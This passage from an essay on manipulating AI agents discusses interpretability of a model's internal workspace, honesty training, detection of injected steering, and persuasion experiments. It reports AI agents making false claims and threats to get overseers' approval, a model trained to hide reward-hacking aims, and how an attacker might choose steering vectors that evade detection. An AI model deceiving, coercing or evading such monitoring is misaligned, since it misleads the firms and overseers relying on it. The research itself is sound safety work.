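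Some evidence points to a single, limited space. About 25 J-lens vectors are active at a time, but many represent aspects of the same thing. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had already read appeared in the lens at any point, however long the list became. When a list changed from animals to colours, the colours quickly displaced the animals. Dehaene and Naccache suggest the contents of this space are best understood as one state of mind. They call the study a landmark, though they initially objected that it hadn't shown ignition, the abrupt all-or-nothing entry of information into the human workspace.

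Gurnee and colleagues then added an experiment that blended the input for two countries in varying proportions. Early layers reflected the blend, while later layers mostly represented one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache still see large differences between language models and the brain, whose workspace sustains its own activity through loops that a language model lacks within a single pass.

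The commentators also disagree about what a workspace would mean for the model. Dehaene and Naccache think that once we understand this kind of information processing in enough detail, nothing about consciousness will be left to explain. Butlin and his co-authors are highly uncertain whether the models have experiences, but think the findings should modestly raise the probability that they do. They add that access to information for reasoning might matter morally even without experience. If so, overwriting the contents of the J-space is a more plausible way of wronging a model than omitting something from its trace. The firm's complaint about a corrupted order doesn't depend on whether the model has experiences or can be wronged.

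### Training a model to reflect

Gurnee and colleagues also found a way to put content into the J-space by training, which they call counterfactual reflection training. The idea is that if a model reasons with representations of what it might say, then changing what it would say on reflection should change how it reasons when nobody asks it to reflect. They applied it to Haiku 4.5 as follows:

1. Collect partly finished tasks, using ten thousand task prompts, and stop each one at a random turn.
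2. Add a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"
3. Give the model twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave, and have it write a reflection that applies the relevant ones to the task.
4. Remove the principles and train the model to produce the reflection from the task and the question alone.

The training didn't directly reward honest behaviour in the tasks, and the researchers never asked for reflections when they evaluated the model. In one set of tests, the model had to summarise work in which an agent had invented a software bug. Its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. In another set, its instructions contained a hidden order to deceive the user, and its deception score fell from 0.38 to 0.05. Words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" became more common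 in the J-space before the model began its answer.

Ablating 176 such words raised the trained model's dishonesty score to 0.22 and left the original model's at 0.25, so nearly all of the improvement depended on them. The result for deception is less clear. Ablating 63 words raised the trained model's score to 0.23, but it also raised the original model's to 0.48, so the gap shrank only from 0.33 to 0.25. Nanda liked the technique but thought that several theories could have predicted its success, so it provides little specific support for the J-space.

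By the J-space criterion, the honesty training engaged the model's reason, because its content entered the J-space and removing that content almost eliminated the training's effect in the tests with invented bugs. The training also resembles persuasion more than most training does, since the reflections give reasons, apply them to particular situations, and come from the model's own writing.

But the model wrote those reflections because it was told to, and the training then made them more likely whether or not they were convincing. The model could never reject a principle because the argument for it was weak. Suppose somebody used the same procedure with the principle that loyalty to supplier B comes before price. The researchers didn't test bad principles, so we don't know how well this would work, but the procedure doesn't distinguish good principles from bad ones. If it worked, the agent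 in Case 5 would consider loyalty to B whenever it compared suppliers, and that influence would meet the criterion.

The training is better described as a kind of moral habituation, like making a pupil write an essay on honesty after every piece of homework. Even if the teacher never argued for honesty and the essays didn't engage the pupil's reason, the pupil may later think of honesty at the right moment and act on it for good reasons. Whether the habit was worth forming depends, for both the pupil and the model, on what it makes them attend to.

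Content that training leaves in the J-space can at least help an auditor. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in the systems that scored its answers, and to hide this aim. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in the lens even when someone asked the model to multiply 17 by 23, but never appeared in a comparison model. A lens might reveal the preference in Case 5 in the same way, if that preference had a readable name. Nanda was impressed, but warned that models may represent deliberately implanted aims unusually prominently, so the method might work less well on models without them.

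### Noticing interference

Another internal criterion is whether the model can detect that somebody is interfering with it. This fits the account of manipulation as hidden influence, because steering would no longer be hidden from a model that could tell when a vector was changing its activations.

Gurnee and colleagues ran a relevant test using a method from earlier work on introspection. They told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked what it detected. They began its reply with a claim that it had found an injected thought. With nothing injected, its most likely answer was "elephant". When they added the vector for "lightning" while the model was reading the question, it answered "lightning" but didn't write about lightning elsewhere in the reply. The model named the injected concept in most trials.

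This is good evidence that a model can name some of its internal contents, but not that it can detect interference. The reply already contained the claim that there was an injected thought, so the model only had to name it. The answer "elephant" shows that it would name a thought even when none had been injected. To test detection, experimenters would have to let the model answer yes or no, and report how often it answered yes with and without an injection.

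Both rates matter because interference is presumably rare. Suppose someone tampers with 100 orders in 10,000, and the purchasing agent detects half of these but also raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of the others. It will raise 50 true alarms and 495 false ones, so about 9 per cent of its alarms will be right. If it raised no false alarms, the firm could trust every alarm but would still miss half of the tampering.

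The model could name concepts from vectors inside the J-space, but the parts of the same concepts outside it produced few correct reports, even at several times the strength. Some attention heads, the components that carry information from one position to another, specialise in relaying J-space content. When the researchers disabled the top 1 per cent of them, correct reports fell from 54 to 9 per cent, while disabling the same number of other heads did not cause a similar drop. An attacker who wanted to avoid detection would therefore look for a vector outside the J-space that still affected the choice. Such vectors had little effect on multi-step reasoning unless they altered the J-space, but a simple choice might be easier to change.

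Other experiments give little reason to expect a warning from the model. When Esakkiraja and colleagues steered models into new decisions, the models often rationalised them. Dehaene and Naccache compare models with people, since both can give false accounts of how they did something. They cite earlier work in which a model's explanation of how it had added two numbers had little to do with the method it had used.

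The "BUT" result suggests that a model might register interference without reporting it. In a related experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 not to think of something while it copied a sentence. The forbidden concept appeared in the J-space anyway, and in most trials so did "damn" and words beginning with "fail". They tentatively interpret these extra words as a trace of self-monitoring, but they haven't ruled out that the instruction itself, rather than the failure to follow it, caused the words to appear.

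Even reliable detection wouldn't make an influence legitimate. Janice could see through her father's guilt trip and still give in, and a purchasing agent might correctly report a vector and still order from B because of it. Most legitimate influences, such as the laboratory report, don't involve any interference to detect. The ability would still be useful for warning the firm of interference, whether or not it determines which influences are illegitimate.

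### Who can look inside

A supervisor can read a trace without any equipment if the developer shows it to her. To use the J-lens, she needs the model's activations, and to build one, she also needs to run calculations backwards through the network. She can do both with an open-weight model. Anthropic has released code, and Nanda made a usable lens from 25 short texts. For a much larger model, his team built a rough version in about an hour on eight powerful processors. Reading the activations then takes one matrix multiplication per layer.

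A firm that rents a closed model normally can't run these checks on its activations. It has to rely on the developer, which is also the party best able to have fine-tuned a preference into the model. If the developer has a commercial arrangement with supplier B, the firm has about as little reason to trust its assurance that the agent's J-space looks normal as its assurance that the agent is impartial. An outside auditor with access to the activations would be better, but the firm would still have to trust someone's report of what the auditor found.

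Reading the output also takes more judgement than reading a trace. Each position in the text yields a separate list of tokens at each layer, so a long contract produces far more lists than a person could check. An automated search could flag words such as "fraud" or "injection", but it wouldn't show whether the agent suspected fraud, was reading about it or was planning it. A sentence in the trace can be misleading, but the supervisor can at least compare its claim with the supplier's documents.

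## Judging influence by whether the model responds to reasons

In Case 4, the purchasing agent's trace discusses the other agent's lopsided comparison, which tested A's parts under heavier loads than B's, and chooses B on that basis. The influence therefore satisfies the disclosure and mediation readings, and it would probably satisfy the J-space criterion too. All these tests depend on the path the influence took, and a bad argument can influence the model through the same path as a good one.

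One could instead judge influence by what the model did with the argument. A buyer that responds to reasons would give a lopsided comparison much less weight than a fair one. Experiments in which one model tries to persuade another give some idea of whether current models do this.

### Good arguments and other means of persuasion

In *How susceptible are LLMs to Logical Fallacies?* (2023), GPT-4 agreed more often with a persuader that used fallacies (67 per cent of cases) than with one that used only logical reasoning (37 per cent). GPT-4 is now an old model, and *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that larger models and reasoning models are harder to persuade. But a model can be hard to persuade because it ignores good and bad arguments alike. *Truth or Sophistry?* (2026) suggests that models that resist fallacies better are also better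 at constructing sound arguments, since DeepSeek-V3 outperformed GPT-4 at both, but two models are too few to establish this.

Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) compared five kinds of appeal. They asked a model which of two opposing positions it preferred on a controversial topic, such as whether universities should keep tenure, and then gave it a message in favour of the other. The message appealed to logic, evidence, authority or urgency, or used anchoring, which presents a demanding goal first so that a milder one seems reasonable. After eight unrelated questions and answers, they asked the model for its position again. The table shows how often the model changed its position and kept the new one. The percentages are consistent with 196 trials each.

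| Appeal | GPT-4.1-nano | Mistral-Nemo-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.5% | 32.7% | 86.7% |
| Logic | 63.3% | 42.3% | 71.9% |
| Evidence | 68.4% | 45.9% | 80.6% |
| Authority | 69.4% | 43.9% | 75.0% |
| Urgency | 66.3% | 41.8% | 65.8% |
| Anchoring | 65.3% | 43.4% | 67.9% |

Logical appeals did slightly worse than appeals to authority on all three models. Evidence did about as well as authority on two models and somewhat better on Llama. With 196 trials each, a gap of six percentage points could easily be due to chance. The models also changed position very often without any appeal, and every appeal made lasting changes less common for Llama. These small models' positions don't seem to have been stable enough for the quality of an argument to matter much.

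However, the experiment compares styles of persuasion, and an appeal to authority isn't always a worse reason than an appeal to logic. The instructions limited each message to one sentence of at most 28 words, which left little room for an argument. The topics also had no objectively correct answer, so nobody can say how often the models should have changed their answers.

Jeong and colleagues also tested whether persuasion affects what an agent does afterwards, an effect they call persuasion propagation. An agent built on GPT-4.1-nano was given an argument on a topic such as the risks of Mars missions, then researched an unrelated subject such as how to quit smoking. In 750 of these runs, the agent took 96 seconds and made 3.1 searches on average, compared with 61 seconds and 2.5 searches in 150 runs that began with a neutral conversation. But 150 runs with no earlier conversation took 83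 seconds, so part of the gap may be due to the neutral conversation shortening the work. Agents that changed their opinion also behaved much like those that didn't, making 3.2 searches compared with 3.0.

A more direct manipulation had a clearer effect. In 250 runs of each kind, the agent made an average of 3.2 searches when the researchers told it that it believed a claim and should act accordingly, compared with 4.4 when told that it disbelieved the claim. A view about Mars is no reason to search less thoroughly for advice on smoking. If an influence like this changed how many suppliers the purchasing agent checked, the firm could reasonably complain even if the agent's opinions about suppliers stayed the same.

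### Arguments that the target could have checked

The overseer experiments by Smith and colleagues come closer to Case 4, because every request contained a flaw that justified rejecting it. An overseer that responded only to good reasons would have rejected almost all of them, however well the other agent argued. In the runs that tested deception, overseers approved 43 per cent of requests when the other agent had made a false claim and 27 per cent when it hadn't. In the data-protection setting, the rates were 48 and 16 per cent. The overseer in that setting had the policy and the description of the proposed feature in its context, and the researchers counted a claim as false only if the scenario's documents contradicted it. The overseer could therefore have caught many of the false claims by checking them against its context.

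In code review the gap was only 48 to 44 per cent. Most of the approvals without a false claim relied partly on statements about how the software would run, such as which traffic would reach it. The other agent had no way of knowing these things, and the documents neither confirmed nor contradicted them, but the overseer repeated them as facts. These comparisons are observational, since nobody assigned false claims at random, but they show that a target can go wrong either by overlooking a contradiction or by accepting something that nobody in the conversation could know.

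The persuasion runs weren't purely honest either. The other agent's instructions forbade it to invent facts, but 57 per cent of these runs contained a false claim. The estimated effect was nearly as large when runs with false claims were excluded, so those claims don't explain all of it. Appeals to authority appeared in 87 per cent of the persuasion runs. One agent reframed a failure rate of 0.25 per cent as a 99.75 per cent match with the required output.

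Repetition also seems to have mattered. Persuasion had raised approvals by 1.5 percentage points at the overseer's first reply and by 19 at the eighth turn. The later turns brought new arguments as well as more chances to give in, so the figures don't show whether the overseers were convinced or worn down. To find out, an experimenter would have to repeat the same argument in one set of runs and offer a new one each turn in another.

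### Receptivity and reactivity

On Fischer and Ravizza's account of responsibility, the mechanism behind a person's actions must respond to reasons, which requires receptivity and reactivity. Receptivity is the ability to recognise reasons. The purchasing agent lacks receptivity to the flaw in its comparison if it doesn't notice that the two sets of parts carried different loads. Reactivity is the ability to choose and act on the reasons one recognises. The agent lacks it if it notices the flaw and writes that the comparison is worthless, but still orders from B because of the comparison.

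They require much more receptivity than reactivity. To be receptive, a mechanism must recognise reasons in a pattern that an outsider can understand. An agent that counted a 10 per cent failure rate against a supplier, but not a 20 per cent rate, would not qualify. To be reactive, the mechanism need only act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise in at least one possible situation. They require so little reactivity because people who see what they ought to do and fail to do it are usually still responsible.

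The weak reasons-responsiveness that *Against Coercion* looks for in language models requires only that a model can recognise a sufficient reason and act on it. That standard is too low for a firm choosing a model to do its buying, though it may be sensible for deciding whether something is an agent. A model that gave up supplier B only if B's factory had burned down would meet the standard. The firm needs to know how closely the model's orders follow the strength of the reasons, which is a matter of degree.

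### Varying the quality of the reason

To measure this, an experimenter can send the agent two messages that differ only in how good a reason they give. Both come from the same sender, have the same length and tone, and conclude that B's parts last longer. One reports tests of both suppliers' parts under the same load. The other reports tests of A's parts under heavy load and B's under light load, and states this openly. The experimenter runs the agent many times with each message and calculates

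quality effect = P(B | good reason) − P(B | bad reason).

A model that responds to reasons should show a large quality effect, and its choice after the bad reason should barely differ from its choice with no message. One pair of messages isn't enough, because the model might detect this flaw and miss others. The experimenter needs many pairs with different flaws, including some in which the good reason favours A.

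Psychologists make a similar distinction about people. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) describes the Elaboration Likelihood Model, a theory of persuasion in which people either examine a message (the central route) or judge it by rules of thumb (the peripheral route). A large quality effect would suggest that a language model does something like examining the message, wherever in the model this happens.

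*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) uses a related design on four small open models. A model first answers a question. In one condition, the user then suggests a wrong answer and asks whether the model is sure. In another, the model receives a reference note containing evidence, and in a third, the user presents the same evidence as a personal opinion. By the paper's standard, a well-behaved model should rarely give in to bare pressure but should correct its mistakes when it receives evidence, whoever supplies it. The design separates reasons from pressure, but it also needs misleading notes, because a model that believed every reference note would correct its mistakes too.

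### Two checks and an example

In the first check, the experimenter follows the original message with a rebuttal and measures how much of the message's effect on the agent remains. In the second, the experimenter tells the agent about the influence, for example by explaining that the sender works for supplier B and wants to change the agent's choice.

Suppose the firm is choosing between two models, M and N, and runs each one 200 times in every condition. These invented results give the share of runs in which each model orders from B.

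| What the model receives | M | N |
|---|---|---|
| No message | 10% | 10% |
| The bare claim that B's parts last longer | 52% | 14% |
| The lopsided comparison | 62% | 18% |
| The sound report | 70% | 70% |
| The lopsided comparison and a sound rebuttal | 30% | 11% |
| The sound report and a worthless rebuttal | 33% | 67% |
| The lopsided comparison and a warning about the sender | 58% | 14% |
| The sound report and a warning about the sender | 66% | 64% |

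M's quality effect is 8 percentage points and N's is 52, a difference the firm would have missed if it had tested only the sound report, where the models look identical. With 200 runs in each condition, M's figure has a margin of error of about 9 points, so M may not respond to the quality of the reason at all. About 2,000 runs in each condition would narrow the margin to 3 points. The bare claim alone would have produced most of the report's effect on M.

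M's orders from B fall from 62 to 30 per cent after a sound rebuttal, but they fall almost as much when a worthless rebuttal, such as a complaint about the laboratory's typeface, is made against a sound report. M seems to follow whichever message came last, yet it would pass a check that used only sound rebuttals. The check therefore has to vary the quality of the rebuttal as well as the quality of the original reason.

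The warning is harder to interpret. An influence that depends on secrecy should weaken when the model learns of it, but a good report should keep most of its influence, because its tests are sound whoever sent them. N gives the report slightly less weight after the warning, which is reasonable when the sender has an interest in the result. But steering can also survive a warning, since steered models barely changed their manner when users asked them to. An influence that survives may therefore be a good reason or something that doesn't respond to reasons at all. The rebuttal helps to tell them apart, because a sound rebuttal should remove the effect of a reason but may do little against a steering vector. The experimenter should also give the warning in runs without any message, in case the warning itself changes the choice.

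### Influences that give no reason

A steering vector doesn't offer a reason whose quality an experimenter could vary, but the experimenter can still measure whether the vector changes how the model responds to other reasons. Suppose a vector multiplies N's odds of choosing B by ten, as the Bayesian account of steering would suggest. N would then choose B in 69 per cent of runs with the lopsided comparison and 96 per cent with the sound report. The quality effect would fall from 52 points to 27, although the ratio of the two odds would stay the same. For the firm, the fall in the quality effect is a better guide than the unchanged ratio, because a bad argument would now usually lead N to order B.

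The same approach works for fine-tuning, where it has a clear advantage over rules about the route an influence takes. If A's parts last longer, an agent trained to care about durability should switch to A, while an agent trained to favour B should stay with B or need much stronger evidence to switch. An experimenter can test for this favouritism by swapping the suppliers' names in every document and checking whether the agent's choice follows the facts or the name. This separates training the firm wants from training it would object to, without requiring anyone to decide when the model became able to reason or whether it could have consented.

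To test the influence of the director's note, the experimenter would vary who wrote it and how close the suppliers are on price, quality and delivery. If the firm lets the director settle ties, her note should decide a tie and have no effect when supplier A is clearly better. An agent could pass this test without mentioning her. A sound report that settles an easy choice before the trace begins would also pass.

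### Which reasons count

Somebody has to decide which message gives the better reason. This is easy for the two load tests but harder for messages that appeal to a source. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) found that models weigh identical content differently depending on its attributed source. That could be a bias, or it could be sensible, because a metallurgist's opinion about wear is better evidence than a receptionist's. To tell which, the experimenter would have to vary the source's reliability and status separately, for example by comparing a junior engineer who has tested the parts with a senior manager who hasn't.

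The more capable models in the same study resisted a majority but gave in to a unanimous group. Agreement is strong evidence when five engineers have tested the parts separately, but five copies of one model that read the same brochure add almost nothing to the opinion of one. A model that gives in equally to both groups is responding to how many agree, and it would be easy to exploit because anyone who can run one agent can usually run five.

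Some good evidence, like the stolen answer key in the hint experiments, also shouldn't influence the model. Joseph Raz called a reason not to act on certain other reasons an exclusionary reason. The firm's rules can give the agent such a reason, for example by forbidding it to consider confidential prices leaked from a rival bidder. The test must then reward the agent for keeping its choice the same, however informative the leaked prices are.

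For an agent with a job, the employer's purposes and rules settle many of these questions, but not all. For example, a firm might want its agent to disregard evidence that supplier B uses forced labour. An agent that complied would respond well to the firm's reasons and badly to moral ones. The test can measure either response, but it doesn't show which matters more. If the concern is wronging the model, the relevant reasons might be the model's own, and it is unclear whether current models have any.

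### Exploiting a responsive target

A manipulator can use good reasons, as Gorin argues, and a target that responds well to reasons is in some ways easier to lead. Suppose a laboratory has run ten fair comparisons of suppliers A and B, and A won seven. The other agent sends the purchasing agent only the three that B won. Each report is accurate, and the purchasing agent gives each its proper weight. If it begins with even odds, and each result is twice as likely when the winner is the better supplier, the three reports give odds of 8 to 1 in favour of B. All ten results would have given odds of 16 to 1 in favour of A.

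The buyer could protect itself by asking how many tests there were. An experimenter can check for this caution by telling the buyer in some runs that seven more reports exist, and seeing whether it becomes less confident or asks for them. This extends the test to reasons about how the evidence was selected. But if the sender fabricates a report that looks exactly like a sound one, even a responsive buyer will treat the two alike, and its quality effect for that pair will be zero. The fault then lies with the sender rather than with the buyer's reasoning.

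Making the model more stubborn can also make it less responsive to good evidence. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) treats sycophancy about facts as a failure of learning from the prompt, in which a claim influences the model more than it should as evidence. The researchers removed a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy in open models. This greatly reduced sycophancy and left most other abilities intact, but it also made the models less responsive to corrections from reliable sources. A buyer modified this way might resist the lopsided comparison but also ignore a genuine safety recall.

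So an influence can pass the test and still be illegitimate. Passing rules out the complaint that the agent gave the wrong weight to the reasons it saw, but the complaint about the three selected reports is that someone controlled which reasons the agent saw.

### One order or many

The test describes how a model tends to behave over many runs, but the firm may want to know about one particular order. Suppose N receives the lopsided comparison and orders from B. It would have done so in 10 per cent of runs without any message and does so in 18 per cent with it. If the message never turns an order for B into one for A, the chance that it made the difference in this case is

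(0.18 − 0.10) / 0.18 ≈ 44%.

The same calculation gives 84 per cent for M. So an order from a model that handles bad arguments well may still result from a bad argument, and the test can't establish for certain whether it did.

Fischer and Ravizza's account has a related difficulty. They ask whether the mechanism that actually produced an action responds to reasons, so they have to keep that mechanism fixed while imagining different reasons. They give no general rule for when two cases involve the same mechanism and rely on intuition instead. A language model keeps the same weights, but it may recall one answer and work out another step by step, so a model tested on difficult purchases might handle easy ones quite differently.

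An investigator can partly close the gap by replaying the order. The firm can keep the documents, messages and settings from that day, replace the lopsided comparison with a fair one, and run the agent again several hundred times. This still produces a rate and can't settle what happened in the original run, but the rate is for that purchase, not purchases in general. People accept similar evidence from an inspector, who usually has to test a shop's scales today to judge whether a customer was overcharged last Tuesday.

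### What the influencer intended

The test also doesn't show whether the sender made the lopsided comparison by mistake or on purpose. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes manipulation by AI systems in terms of incentives, intent, covertness and harm. The reason-quality test measures none of these directly, although telling the model about the influence gives some indication of whether the effect depends on covertness.

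An investigator can test the sender in a similar way. Carroll and colleagues discuss a proposal by Kenton and others to identify agents as systems that would act differently if their actions affected the world differently. In the purchasing example, an investigator could change which supplier the laboratory reports favour and see which reports the other agent passes on. If it forwards every sound report, its selection depends on the buyer's reasons, but if it forwards only those that favour B, its selection depends on its own goal. An investigator using an account of manipulation like Renzo's would look for the second pattern. A short test wouldn't expose the patient liar, who would pass until the day he lied.

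Asking the influencing agent is less reliable. Smith and colleagues asked these agents after each run whether they had said anything they believed to be false. In the deception runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 acknowledged 18 per cent of its false claims and Gemini 3.1 Pro acknowledged all of them. The models may have differed in candour or in what they counted as false.

How much the missing intent matters depends on the complaint. To blame the sender, one needs to know what it was trying to do. A firm that wants a sound order can often manage without knowing this, because an honest mistake can harm it as much as deception.

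### What traces and activations still contribute

The reason-quality test can show that a model gives a bad argument too much weight without showing why. The trace can help to separate failures of receptivity, where the model doesn't recognise the flaw, from failures of reactivity, where it recognises the flaw but doesn't act on it. If the purchasing agent writes that the loads were different and then orders from B, the failure is probably one of reactivity. Similarly, models under pressure from a user have reached the right answer in their traces and then given the wrong one. A trace that never mentions the loads is more ambiguous, because the agent may have noticed the difference without writing it down.

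Activations can help with the silent cases. If words such as "misleading" appear in the J-space when the comparison is lopsided but not when it is fair, the agent may be detecting the flaw even though its order doesn't reflect it. Developers would then need to work on how the agent uses that information. But if sycophantic and sensible updating share weights, as the pruning results suggest, an internal difference between them may be hard to find.

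The trace also helps the experimenter decide what to vary. If it relies on a delivery date, the experimenter can change that date and see whether the order changes. Without the trace, the experimenter would have to search through every figure in the file. The trace doesn't have to be complete or faithful for this purpose, since the experiment will show whether the date mattered.

The overseers' replies to threats show how text and behaviour can be used together. Smith and colleagues had turned off the overseers' reasoning, so the only text was their replies to the other agent. Of the rejections that followed a threat, 80 per cent named the coercion and 77 per cent stated that it had no bearing on the assessment. In the approvals, 71 sentences mentioned the threats or their costs, and none gave them as a reason to approve. An overseer that had given in might well have written the same thing.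 But the models that made more threats did not win approval more often. Claude Opus 4.6, which almost never made threats, won approval in 18 per cent of its coercion runs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20, which made them in every run, won it in 13 and 12 per cent. The three models' arguments also differed in other respects, so a proper test would send the overseer the same arguments with and without the threat.
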